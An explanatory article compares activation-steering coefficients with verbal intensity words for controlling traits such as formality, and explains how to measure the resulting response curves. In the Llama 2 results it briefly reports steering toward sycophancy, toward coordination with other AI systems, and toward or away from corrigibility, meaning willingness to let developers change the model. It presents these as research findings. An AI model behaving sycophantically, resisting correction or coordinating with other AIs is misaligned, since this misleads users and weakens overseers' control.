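# Setting how strongly a language model shows a trait: steering coefficients and verbal intensity modifiers

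## Two ways to set how strongly a trait shows

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It can write the same email casually, politely or as formally as a solicitor's letter, and the person using it often wants something in between. Suppose someone wants the note "Can't make Thursday, does Friday work?" to be a little more formal but not stiff. "I'm afraid I can't make Thursday. Would Friday suit you?" would do, but "I regret to inform you that I shall be unable to attend" would be too stiff. Formality is a *trait*, a property of text that comes in degrees, like positive sentiment or the strength of a persona (a character that the model plays).

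A writer can set how formal an email is with words in the prompt, the text that the model receives, such as "make this slightly more formal" or "formality 3 out of 7". The word or number that sets the amount is an *intensity modifier*. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead use activation steering. They find a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with formal writing, then push the computation along that direction while the model writes. A single number, the *steering coefficient*, sets the size of the push. At 0 the model runs as usual. A larger coefficient should make the email more formal, and a negative one should make it less formal.

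### What the coefficient multiplies

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. A trait has to show up in these probabilities. In a more formal email, for example, "Would" becomes a more likely opening than "Does", and the probabilities of many later tokens shift in similar small ways.

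A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that is 1,600 long in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers. Each layer uses these vectors to compute a change, then adds it to them. The running total is the *residual stream*, which the model converts into next-token probabilities after the last layer. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors *activations*. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, whereas the model's weights stay the same for every text.

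Since each layer works by adding to the stream, an outsider can add something too. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the step as

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the *steering vector* and α is the steering coefficient. The arrow means that the sum replaces the old value of h. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered numbers.

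The vector v usually comes from a subtraction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the example of making a model safer about running code. They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, record the activations at the chosen layer, average them for each set, and subtract the malicious average from the safe one. For the email, the two sets would be formal and informal texts. The subtraction largely cancels what the sets have in common and leaves the differences between them, which may include unintended ones. If the formal examples are also longer, for instance, the vector can partly reflect length as well as formality.

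Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, illustrate the arithmetic with a hypothetical model whose residual stream holds only one number per token. Just before layer 6, the prompt "I love dogs" has the values −10, 20, 35 and 5, for a start-of-text marker and the three words. The prompt "wedding" has the values −10 and 36 there. Steering towards weddings with a coefficient of 1 adds these two values to the first two positions of "I love dogs", which become −20 and 56, and leaves the others unchanged. With a coefficient of 2 the first two positions become −30 and 92, and with 0.5 they become −15 and 38. The formula allows the coefficient α to be any number.

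A direction can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to break activations into many parts, called *features*, of which only a few are active at once. Many features match a concept that a person can name. Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. *Clamping* a feature fixes its activation at a chosen value on every token, whatever the text would have produced, while the steering formula adds the same vector to the existing activations.

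### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Before 2023, researchers searched for steering vectors with gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used to train models. Turner and colleagues instead took a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations of one from those of the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's residual stream. With that vector added, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult continued it with a declaration of love.

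Their more careful tests used a vector for weddings in GPT-2-XL. They measured the model's perplexity on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words. Perplexity is higher when a model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next. Steering lowered perplexity on the wedding documents, and the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings. When the model continued "I went up to my friend and said", steering at the best layer raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

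An experiment by Turner and colleagues suggests that a steering vector does more than add a hidden word to the prompt, and so that steering and prompting are distinct ways to ask for more formality. Using GPT-2-XL, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence in place of the vector. On sentences about weddings, the word and the vector helped about equally, lowering perplexity to 0.890 and 0.875 of its normal level. On unrelated sentences, the word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. The result is weak evidence of how a good prompt would perform today, because a single word is a crude prompt and GPT-2-XL is a small model that wasn't trained to follow instructions.

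These wedding tests all held the coefficient at 1. They established the then-new result that adding a vector changes next-token probabilities in the intended direction, but did not measure how the effect grows as the coefficient rises. Turner and colleagues also reported that the "Love" vector did nothing useful without "Hate" subtracted from it, and that a wedding vector at a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences. An earlier version of the paper reported the best results then known on reducing toxic language and on turning negative sentiment positive. The text for the ICLR 2025 conference, which appears under Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, omits that claim because stronger methods had appeared and steering did not hold up on a second toxicity dataset.

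In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) then averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of varied pairs of prompts, arguing that this would reduce the noise from accidental differences within any single pair. The two prompts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question with different final answer letters, one matching the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. They added the averaged difference at every token position after the user's prompt, with both positive and negative coefficients, whereas Turner and colleagues had added theirs only at the beginning. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal, on the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2.

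This recipe is still in use. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes averaging as a way to get a more stable direction, and *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that most ways of learning a steering vector start from such a set of positive and negative examples. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a mean difference over pairs, multiplied by α and added to the residual stream, with random vectors of the same length as a control. Experiments that share this formula can still differ in the layer, the token positions and the examples used to compute v, so a coefficient of 2 in one experiment has no fixed relation to a coefficient of 2 in another.

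### A number against an adverb

Turner and colleagues give one argument for the coefficient: "Activation additions can be continuously weighted, while prompts are discrete." A token is either in the prompt or it isn't, but with a coefficient the user can get more of the trait by raising a number and leaving the prompt alone. Panickssery and colleagues made a similar argument when they found that steering could move most of their behaviours further than a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) did by itself. They hypothesised that the multiplier allows precise control over the amount, and that averaging over many examples isolates the behaviour better than a written instruction can. They granted that better prompts might have closed the gap.

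The coefficient can vary continuously, but the text may not change as gradually. How the text changes depends on how the later layers process the altered residual stream, and there is no reason to expect their response to be proportional to the coefficient.

Adverbs look much less promising. "Slightly" has no fixed size, and a slightly formal text message differs from a slightly formal letter to a judge. Writing "3 out of 7" doesn't solve this, because the 3 is another token, and the model must have learned in training what a 3 on such a scale should sound like. But developers train chat models to follow instructions. Panickssery and colleagues note that the Llama 2 Chat models learned to adapt their responses to the system prompt. No one trained GPT-2-XL to handle a vector added to its residual stream. Dependence on context can even help. "Slightly more formal" describes a change relative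 to the draft, so a model that follows the phrase well would do little to an email that is already formal. The steering formula adds the same αv to a formal draft and a casual one.

The two methods also differ in who can use them. Prompting works through any interface that accepts text. Steering needs software that can record and change activations while the model runs. Turner and colleagues point out that this rules out users who can reach a commercial model only through a company's interface. Anthropic likewise says that its users cannot manipulate features as its researchers did. A company could steer its own model, and anyone who runs a model with public weights can steer that model.

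Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Finding good settings takes more work because the user has to choose the prompts, the layer and the coefficient. Turner and colleagues concede that this makes their method less convenient than writing a prompt. But a vector uses none of the model's limited prompt space.

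### Four questions in one

Asking whether a control works as a dial combines four questions, and a control can do well on one and badly on another.

At minimum, a higher setting should never give less of the trait. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model assigned to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 questions not used to build the vectors. For corrigibility, here the willingness to let developers change the model, coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 gave 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. For sycophancy they gave 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the sycophancy vector produced slightly less sycophancy than adding nothing. A system prompt that called for hallucination (stating made-up things as fact) also scored lower than no system prompt, 0.52 against 0.54. With 50 questions, gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 may well be noise. Even so, a control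 that doesn't increase a trait when turned up has no usable scale above zero.

*Evenness* is whether equal steps in the setting produce equal steps in the trait. Corrigibility scores rise with the setting, but by 0.12 from −1 to 0 and by 0.26 from 0 to 1. Scores for coordination with other AI systems rise by 0.02 and 0.17 over the same steps. Some of this unevenness may come from measuring the trait as a probability, which has little room to fall once it is already low. Three settings are also too few to draw a curve. Evenness is hard to define for adverbs, because nobody has fixed how far "slightly" lies from "somewhat". A numbered scale in the prompt at least implies a spacing that someone can check.

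A third question is whether the same setting has the same effect on different prompts. A coefficient's effect depends on the length of the vector it multiplies, so Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their seven vectors to a common length, making a coefficient of 1 the same size of push for each behaviour. Pushes of equal size can still have different effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model in which every context belongs to a single concept, that the coefficient at which a given token's probability peaks varies with the context. They take this as a reason to choose a new coefficient for each prompt. They acknowledge that the single-concept assumption is unrealistic, but it simplifies the problem, and the peak still varies.

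How even and consistent the settings must be depends on the product. A pair of buttons marked "more formal" and "less formal" can work even if the steps are uneven and their effect varies from one email to the next, because the user sees the result and can press again. A saved preference such as "always write at formality 4" is useless unless 4 produces roughly the same formality in every email.

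Finally, the *text has to stay good*. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger coefficients made the writing worse, as rated by both human readers and GPT-4, so they restricted the range of coefficients. In later results from Turner and colleagues, steering film reviews from positive to negative raised the success rate from 0.207 to 0.395 but also raised the perplexity of the output from 17.2 to 29.2.

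Steering can also do damage that a reader of the email would not see. On a general-knowledge test with two possible answers per question, the unsteered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Panickssery and colleagues report no significant effect from steering at coefficients of 1 and −1, and most of their scores stay close to 0.63. But subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, a loss of nearly half the model's margin over guessing, which scores about 0.5.

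## How to measure whether an intensity control works

Testing an intensity control produces a *response curve*, which plots the trait's measured intensity against the requested level or the coefficient. The Llama 2 results above come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't cover free text. A fuller test runs many prompts at many settings, scores every response, and then summarizes the scores in a few numbers.

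### Running the test

The prompts have to allow answers that show the trait to different degrees. "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" has one good answer, while "What do you think of your neighbour's barking dog?" can be answered with many degrees of anger. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 300 open-ended queries for each trait. Each query had to allow a different answer at each of the ten levels on their intensity scale. Every setting gets the same prompts, so that differences between settings can't come from the prompts.

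A tester who uses prompts to choose settings should hold some out for testing. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered with a learned transformation of the activations whose strength is a single number. For each trait, they used ten questions to find the strength that gave the most of the trait while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100, then tested that strength on ten new questions. On these, coherence stayed at 75 or above for only one of the three main traits on Llama-3.1-8B, two on Qwen3-8B and all three on Gemma-3-4B.

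The model then answers every prompt at every setting, including a baseline with no steering and no intensity modifier. Because the program picks tokens partly at random, one response per prompt is a noisy sample. Jin and colleagues generated ten responses per question, or 100 per setting on the new questions.

Each response then gets separate scores for the trait, coherence (whether the text is intelligible) and relevance (whether it answers the prompt). A response that repeats "wonderful" forty times may score high on happiness but is incoherent. A cheerful, fluent paragraph about the weather is coherent but irrelevant if the prompt asked for a refund letter. Adding the three scores together would hide which one was low.

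### Scoring the trait

Many researchers use a *judge model*, a language model that reads a definition of the trait and a response and returns a rating. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini with a scale from 0 to 100. They averaged the judge's possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each. If the judge gives 70 a probability of 60% and 80 a probability of 40%, the score is 74. This helps because judges tend towards round numbers. The rating prompt in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tells the judge not to round to fives and tens.

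A judge's ratings have no fixed unit, so the step from 20 to 40 may not be the same size as the step from 60 to 80, and 60 for humour may not match 60 for sycophancy. Yes/no labels are even coarser. At each coefficient, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a judge label 32 completions for each of 12 prompts as showing the concept or not. The share of "yes" labels can rise gradually with the coefficient, but a share of 50% could mean either that every text is half as evil as it could be or that half the texts are evil.

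Asking which of two responses shows more of the trait avoids the need for a scale. Judges can favour a response because of its position, so Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, presented each pair in both orders and combined the verdicts:

s(i, j) = ½ [J(i, j) + 1 − J(j, i)]

J(i, j) is the judge's verdict when response i comes first. It is 1 if the judge picks i, 0 if it picks j and 0.5 for a tie. A judge that always picks the first response gives J = 1 in both orders, so s is 0.5 and the bias cancels out. The team also tried having the judge rank all the responses at once, but it put the first response in last place far too often.

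Zhou and colleagues turned pairwise verdicts into *Elo ratings*, the system that chess uses to rank players. The ratings R are the numbers that best reproduce the verdicts under this formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

A rating gap of 100 points means a 64% chance that the judge picks the higher-rated text as the more intense. A gap of 200 means 76%, and 400 means 91%. On one anger scale, "I respect your opinion" sits near 1,290 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" near 2,130.

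Comparing every pair of responses is expensive, since 300 queries at ten levels produce 3,000 responses and about 4.5 million pairs. Zhou and colleagues first rated a library of 300 sentences thoroughly, then compared each new response only with library sentences of similar rating. In a simulation, this method needed as little as a third of the comparisons that other strategies did. Comparisons between similarly rated texts are also more informative, because a predictable verdict gives little information about the size of the gap.

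Elo ratings are relative, so adding 500 to all of them would change nothing. A tester therefore has to decide which rating counts as "not angry" and which as "as angry as we want". Zhou and colleagues chose these two ratings by reading examples. Equal rating gaps also mean that two pairs are equally easy to tell apart, which may not be what a user means by equal steps in anger.

A program can measure some traits by counting. Zhou and colleagues measured conciseness by the number of words, which is free and gives the same answer every time. But a reply can also be short because it leaves out half of what the user asked for. Counts work less well for traits such as formality. Counting contractions would flag "Can't make Thursday" as informal, but it would miss the difference between "Would Friday suit you?" and "I regret to inform you", neither of which has a contraction.

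With multiple-choice questions, a tester can skip the text altogether and read the trait from the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the difference

m = logit(trait answer) − logit(opposite answer)

m has no upper or lower limit, unlike the probabilities in the Llama 2 results above. With two options, the probability of the trait answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so raising m from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising m from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98.

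The logit difference is precise and takes little compute, but it describes only the choice of a single answer token. A model that prefers the sycophantic option may still write a blunt email. The answer labels also affect the measurement. Tan and colleagues balanced which label went with the trait answer, and still found that the average effect of steering depended on whether that label was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No".

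### Checking the judge against people

A judge model's scores are useful only if people would give similar ones. A judge can put responses in the wrong order, or put them in the right order on a scale that people don't share. The second problem can still distort measurements of evenness, which depend on the scale. In *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), which scored the behaviour of people working with AI on a small sample, the judge and raters agreed better on Spearman correlation, which depends only on order, than on weighted kappa, which also penalises differences in level.

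Many checks only test whether the judge can tell extremes apart. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) showed people pairs in which the judge scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Passing such a check supports claims that a trait is present or absent, but doesn't show whether the judge can tell 40 from 55, as it must to evaluate an intensity control. In a more demanding check, Zhou and colleagues sampled pairs with rating gaps of many sizes and compared how often people chose the higher-rated text with how often the Elo formula predicted they would. The observed and predicted rates matched closely with GPT-4 as the judge and less closely with GPT-3.5.

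*Steering at the Source* (2026) checked the trait judge and the coherence judge separately. To test the trait judge, the researchers used pairs in which both texts were highly coherent, so that human raters couldn't choose between them by spotting an incoherent one. The raters agreed with the judge on all 10 pairs for several personas. But 10 pairs is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with a rater only three times in four would still match on all 10 about 6% of the time.

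The best reference point for a judge's agreement with people is how well people agree with each other. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) found that, for refusal on a 0-to-1 scale, the judge's scores differed from the human raters' by 0.21 on average, while the raters' scores differed from each other's by 0.09. It also reports Bland–Altman bias, the average signed gap between judge and people, of +0.12 for refusal and −0.20 for a persona based on Indian culture. A judge biased in opposite directions on two traits can make one control look stronger than another when readers would see no difference. The same table reports 100% agreement "within ±1", but this is uninformative if the raters used the same 0-to-1 scale, because no two scores could differ by more than 1.

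Two larger checks of judge models against human ratings gave stronger results. *PERSONA* (2026) had three experts rate 200 responses and added a second judge model from a different company. The average correlation between judge and experts was 0.91, and for one trait the average scores from both judges and the experts all fell between 3.40 and 3.45. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge in its slider study with three human ratings on each of 126 outputs and got a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This moderate agreement is enough to compare two methods over thousands of outputs but too little to trust a single score.

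### From scores to summary numbers

Consider an invented example. Two controls accept requested levels from 1 to 5, and a judge rates the results on the same scale.

| Control | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Rank correlation | Slope | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

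*Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) measures order. For n levels without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a level's place in the requested order and its place in the measured order. Control B swaps levels 3 and 4, so two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Most readers would call that a pass. But B does nearly all its work between levels 1 and 2, where the score jumps by 2.9, and barely moves after that. It behaves like a switch, and ρ can't show this because it ignores the size of the steps.

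Labroo and colleagues compute ρ for each prompt and then average. With only five levels, the spread of those values is also worth checking. When they asked Llama 3.2-11B for arguments at five levels of clarity, ρ averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.52. Randomly ordering five responses would give an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the requested level had no detectable effect.

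*Slope* measures strength. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores:

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t is the requested level, y_t is the score at that level, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. If requests and scores share a scale, the ideal slope is 1, and Zhang and colleagues report how far each slope is from 1. A raw coefficient has no ideal slope, so the slope only measures how much the trait score changes per unit of the coefficient.

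In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) show that a control can put outputs in nearly the right order while changing their strength much less than requested. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write at a requested level of pleasantness from −1 to +1 and measured the result with a separate scoring model. The correlation between request and result was 0.94, but the average slope, which they call gain, was 0.26. Asking for +1 produced about 0.19. A second scoring model gave similar results, but no human readers checked them.

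A slope is also only a good summary if the response curve is close to a straight line. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) counted a curve as linear only if R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains, was at least 0.90. In the invented example, A has an R² of 0.99 and B has 0.61, so B's slope of 0.70 doesn't describe its curve well.

*Calibration error* measures evenness as the average gap between the requested score r_t and the measured one:

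calibration error = (1/n) Σ |y_t − r_t|

For B, the gaps are 0, 1.9, 1.2, 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.76. When the settings are coefficients or adverbs, the tester first has to decide what each one should produce. Zhou and colleagues spaced the targets evenly between the lowest and highest ratings they wanted:

r_t = R_min + (t − 1)/(n − 1) × (R_max − R_min)

They call the result Mean-MAE. Their text describes an average, but the printed formula doesn't divide by n, so anyone comparing results with theirs should check which version the code uses.

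Some calibration error is easy to correct. Jin and colleagues measured the response at different strengths, fitted a curve that never decreases, and used it to look up the strength for each target score. On Qwen3-8B, target sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced actual scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions, an average gap of about 3.6. The same correction would help control B only if some setting between levels 1 and 2 gives a score between 1.0 and 3.9. A coefficient can be set to 1.5, though the trait in the text may still jump, and there may be no suitable phrase between two verbal levels.

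*Standard deviation across prompts* measures consistency. At level t, with N prompts and y_{p,t} the score for prompt p,

s_t = √( (1/N) Σ_p (y_{p,t} − y_t)² )

and the average of s_t over all levels is what Zhou and colleagues call Mean-STD. Lower is better.

*Range covered* is the gap between the lowest and highest average scores that the control can reach. Jin and colleagues instead counted how many of 28 requests, four target scores for each of seven traits, fell within the measured curve. Llama had 22, Qwen 20 and Gemma 14. Gemma also had the smallest average error, 4.7 points against 6.1 and 6.2 for the other two, but that average excludes the half of the requests that it couldn't reach. Because a control with a narrow range can still have a low error, the two measures are best reported together.

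*Quality loss* is the baseline's coherence or relevance score minus the score at a given setting, or the percentage rise in perplexity. It determines where the *usable range* ends. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) sets the upper limit at the coefficient that gives the most of the trait before perplexity rises by 50% or a coherence benchmark drops by 25%, and the lower limit at the smallest coefficient with a statistically significant effect. A control's range depends heavily on these thresholds, which are judgement calls. Someone drafting legal letters would want stricter ones than someone writing jokes.

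### How an average hides a switch

All these numbers can look perfect for a control that produces no intermediate intensities. In this second invented example, a user asks for four emails at formality levels 1 to 5.

| Email | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Job application | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rescheduling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
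| Thank-you note | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** |

The averages have a rank correlation of 1, a slope of 1 and a calibration error of 0, but no email scores 2, 3 or 4. Each email flips from casual to stiff in a single step, and the averages form a smooth line only because different emails flip at different levels.

Computing the slope for each email doesn't reveal the problem. The four slopes are 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8, which average exactly 1 because the average of the slopes always equals the slope of the averages. The gain that Kim and Khalid use would therefore also be perfect. The problem does show up in the calibration error if the tester takes the gaps email by email before averaging, which raises the error from 0 to 1.0. It also shows up in the standard deviation, which is 2.0 at level 3, the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 5.

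In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers amplified sparse-autoencoder features while a model answered questions, and looked for the strength at which a judge's score for the answers averaged 30 out of 100. Individual answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so few scored near 30. In a simplified model by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, as summarised in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), every context has an S-shaped response curve whose horizontal position depends on the context, which is a reason to expect prompts to flip at different strengths. Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a steering vector varied widely from one input to the next.

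Averaging over repeated responses to one prompt can hide a switch in the same way. If a setting makes five of ten drafts stiff and leaves five casual, the average is in the middle although no draft is. Jin and colleagues define a request as a target for the average over many responses, which suits a researcher who wants many answers with a given average intensity. Someone sending one email needs to know how much single responses vary at the middle settings, and the simplest way to see this is to plot them all.

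## Setting the level with words

Someone who can only send text to a model has to define every level of a trait in words. For an email assistant with five formality levels, that means writing an instruction for each level, running all five on the same prompts, and rewriting the ones whose outputs are too close in formality or in the wrong order. The first instructions are guesses, because nobody knows in advance how formally a given model will write when told to be "fairly formal."

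### Why an adverb is not a number

Linguists call adjectives such as "tall" and "formal" gradable, because the property can hold to different degrees. "Prime" isn't gradable, because a number is either prime or not. *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021) explains words such as "somewhat" and "extremely" by the degree they require. Mary needs far less height to count as somewhat tall than as extremely tall. This ranks the adverbs but doesn't determine how far apart they are. The degree required also depends on what is being described, so a slightly formal letter to a judge is more formal than a slightly formal text message.

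Older research gives adverbs something closer to numerical values. In 1959 Cliff surveyed people about adverb-adjective phrases and showed, according to *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), that "slightly" and "extremely" can behave as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "slightly" multiplies by 0.5, "very" by 1.25 and "extremely" by 1.5, and that "formal" has an intensity of 2. Then "slightly formal" is 1, "formal" is 2, "very formal" is 2.5 and "extremely formal" is 3. The first step is twice as large as the other two, and an adjective with an intensity of 4 would double every step. So even if the multipliers hold, the same adverbs can give uneven steps for one trait and different spacing for another. The multipliers also come from people's ratings of phrases, whereas a control depends on what a model writes after reading them. *Does Slightly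 Mean Somewhat?* reviews research on probability words in which models' interpretations tended to differ from people's.

Adverbs also differ in which adjectives they go with. *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (2023) notes that "completely" tends to go with extreme adjectives such as "freezing", while other adverbs go with ordinary ones such as "cold". People do say "completely cold", but a designer who uses "slightly", "very" and "completely" with the same adjective may get an odd phrase at the top level. "Completely formal" could mean extremely formal, or formal in every sentence.

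Negated phrases set the level even less reliably. Taken literally, "not very formal" excludes only very formal text, so a formal email, a neutral one and a string of slang all satisfy it. People infer a narrower meaning, and how much narrower depends on the word. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) cites earlier findings that "some" strongly suggests "not all", while "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". English speakers also use "not very formal" as a polite way of saying "casual", so a designer who puts it between "neutral" and "slightly informal" may find that it reads as less formal than both. Describing the wanted style in positive terms avoids the problem.

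Language models represent the order of such words. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, showed that the internal vectors of BERT, an early Google language model, can be used to rank adjectives such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" by intensity. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) applies their method to later models. It derives an intensity direction from the mildest and most extreme words on some scales, then ranks words on other scales by how closely their vectors point along it. But ranking words is easier than writing text that matches them, and a model could rank "very formal" above "formal" and still write the same email for both.

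### Choosing a form and testing it

There are several ways to write a level. For formality, levels 2 and 4 of 5 might look like this:

| Form | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverb and adjective | "slightly informal" | "slightly formal" |
| Different adjectives | "friendly" | "businesslike" |
| Number on a stated scale | "2, where 1 is a text to a friend and 5 a letter to a court" | "4" on the same scale |
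| Worked example | "Can't make Thursday, does Friday work?" | "I'm afraid I can't make Thursday. Would Friday suit you?" |

Adverbs are the quickest to write and can be reused for other traits. Different adjectives can give clearer steps, but each brings its own associations, so "friendly" may add warmth and "businesslike" may make the email shorter. A number suits a slider in an app, and Zhang and colleagues used numeric prompts as a baseline in their slider study. Numbers work better when the prompt describes the endpoints, because the model must otherwise decide what 1 and 5 look like. Worked examples show the level directly but make the prompt longer. The model may also copy an example's length or phrasing, so each level needs examples on several topics.

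Suppose a judge model scores the levels in the first draft of a five-level scale at 1.3, 1.4, 3.0, 4.5 and 4.6. Levels 1 and 2 are almost the same, and so are 4 and 5, so the scale effectively has three levels. The designer needs new phrases that score between 1.4 and 3.0 and between 3.0 and 4.5.

The simplest way to find a phrase for each level is to write more phrases than the scale needs, perhaps twenty, and score them all on the same prompts. For level 2, the designer keeps the phrase whose average score is closest to 2, preferring one whose scores vary little from prompt to prompt. The finished scale then needs a test on held-out prompts, because with twenty candidates, the phrase chosen for each level probably scored close to its target partly by luck.

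### Nine levels of personality

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested graded qualifiers on twelve models, using the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists measure most often: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood) and openness to experience. The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

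The team collected 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and used qualifiers to build nine levels. Level 1 puts "extremely" before every low adjective, level 2 uses "very", level 3 uses the adjectives alone and level 4 adds "a bit". Level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative". Levels 6 to 9 use the high adjectives, first with "a bit", then alone, then with "very" and finally with "extremely". A level 4 prompt, for example, describes someone who is "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on.

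Each of the 2,250 prompts per model combined one level of one trait with one of 50 short biographies. Under each prompt, the model rated 300 statements from a personality questionnaire, one at a time. The ratings gave each trait a score from 1 to 5. The table shows results for six of the twelve models, averaged over the five traits. The gap is the median score at level 9 minus the median at level 1, so it can be at most 4.

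| Model | Rank correlation of level and score | Gap, one trait set | Gap, all five traits set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

For the larger models, the scores follow the order of the levels almost perfectly. Each correlation covers 450 scores, one for each biography at each level, so a high value also means that the biographies didn't disturb the order much. This is good evidence of consistency across prompts, at least when the prompts differ only in a line or two of background.

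High correlations did not always come with a wide range of scores. Mistral 7B Instruct had correlations of 0.76 or higher on the four traits other than agreeableness, yet its median scores moved by only 0.78 of a point on average between "extremely" low and "extremely" high. GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.97 for openness, but its median at "extremely" high was 3.38, not far above the middle of the scale. GPT-4o reached 4.42 with the same words.

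The paper's tables give medians only for levels 1 and 9, so they don't show whether the levels in between are evenly spaced. Plots for one 62-billion-parameter model show its scores rising through all nine levels. Anyone who needs "a bit" to score halfway between "neither" and the bare adjective would have to measure that separately.

Setting all five traits at once was much harder. The prompts covered the 32 combinations of "extremely" low and "extremely" high, and the gap between low and high scores shrank for every model in the table. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, prompts for extremely low neuroticism gave a median of 3.79, above the middle of the scale, and prompts for extremely high neuroticism gave 4.42. The other four traits apparently pushed the score up, possibly because the traits overlap in language. A description of an extremely unfriendly, disorganised person, for example, also suggests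 someone who isn't calm. Sliders for warmth, formality and humour may therefore not work together even if each works when tested alone.

### From questionnaires to written text

A questionnaire is an easy test of a prompt made of trait adjectives, because a model that has just read "I'm extremely talkative" needs only to recognise a near-synonym to agree that it is the life of the party. To check that the levels carry over to writing, Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model from each of four families write social media updates under the same 2,250 prompts. They scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a tool trained on real status updates to estimate personality from text.

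The average rank correlation between level and score was 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.82 for GPT-4o, with the other two models in between. The weakest correlation was 0.47, for Flan-PaLM's openness. These relationships are clear but well below the questionnaire results for the same models. Errors in the scoring tool may explain some of the drop, but the figures can't separate them from weaker control over the trait. Either way, a correlation of 0.97 on a questionnaire is a poor guide to how well a slider will work in emails.

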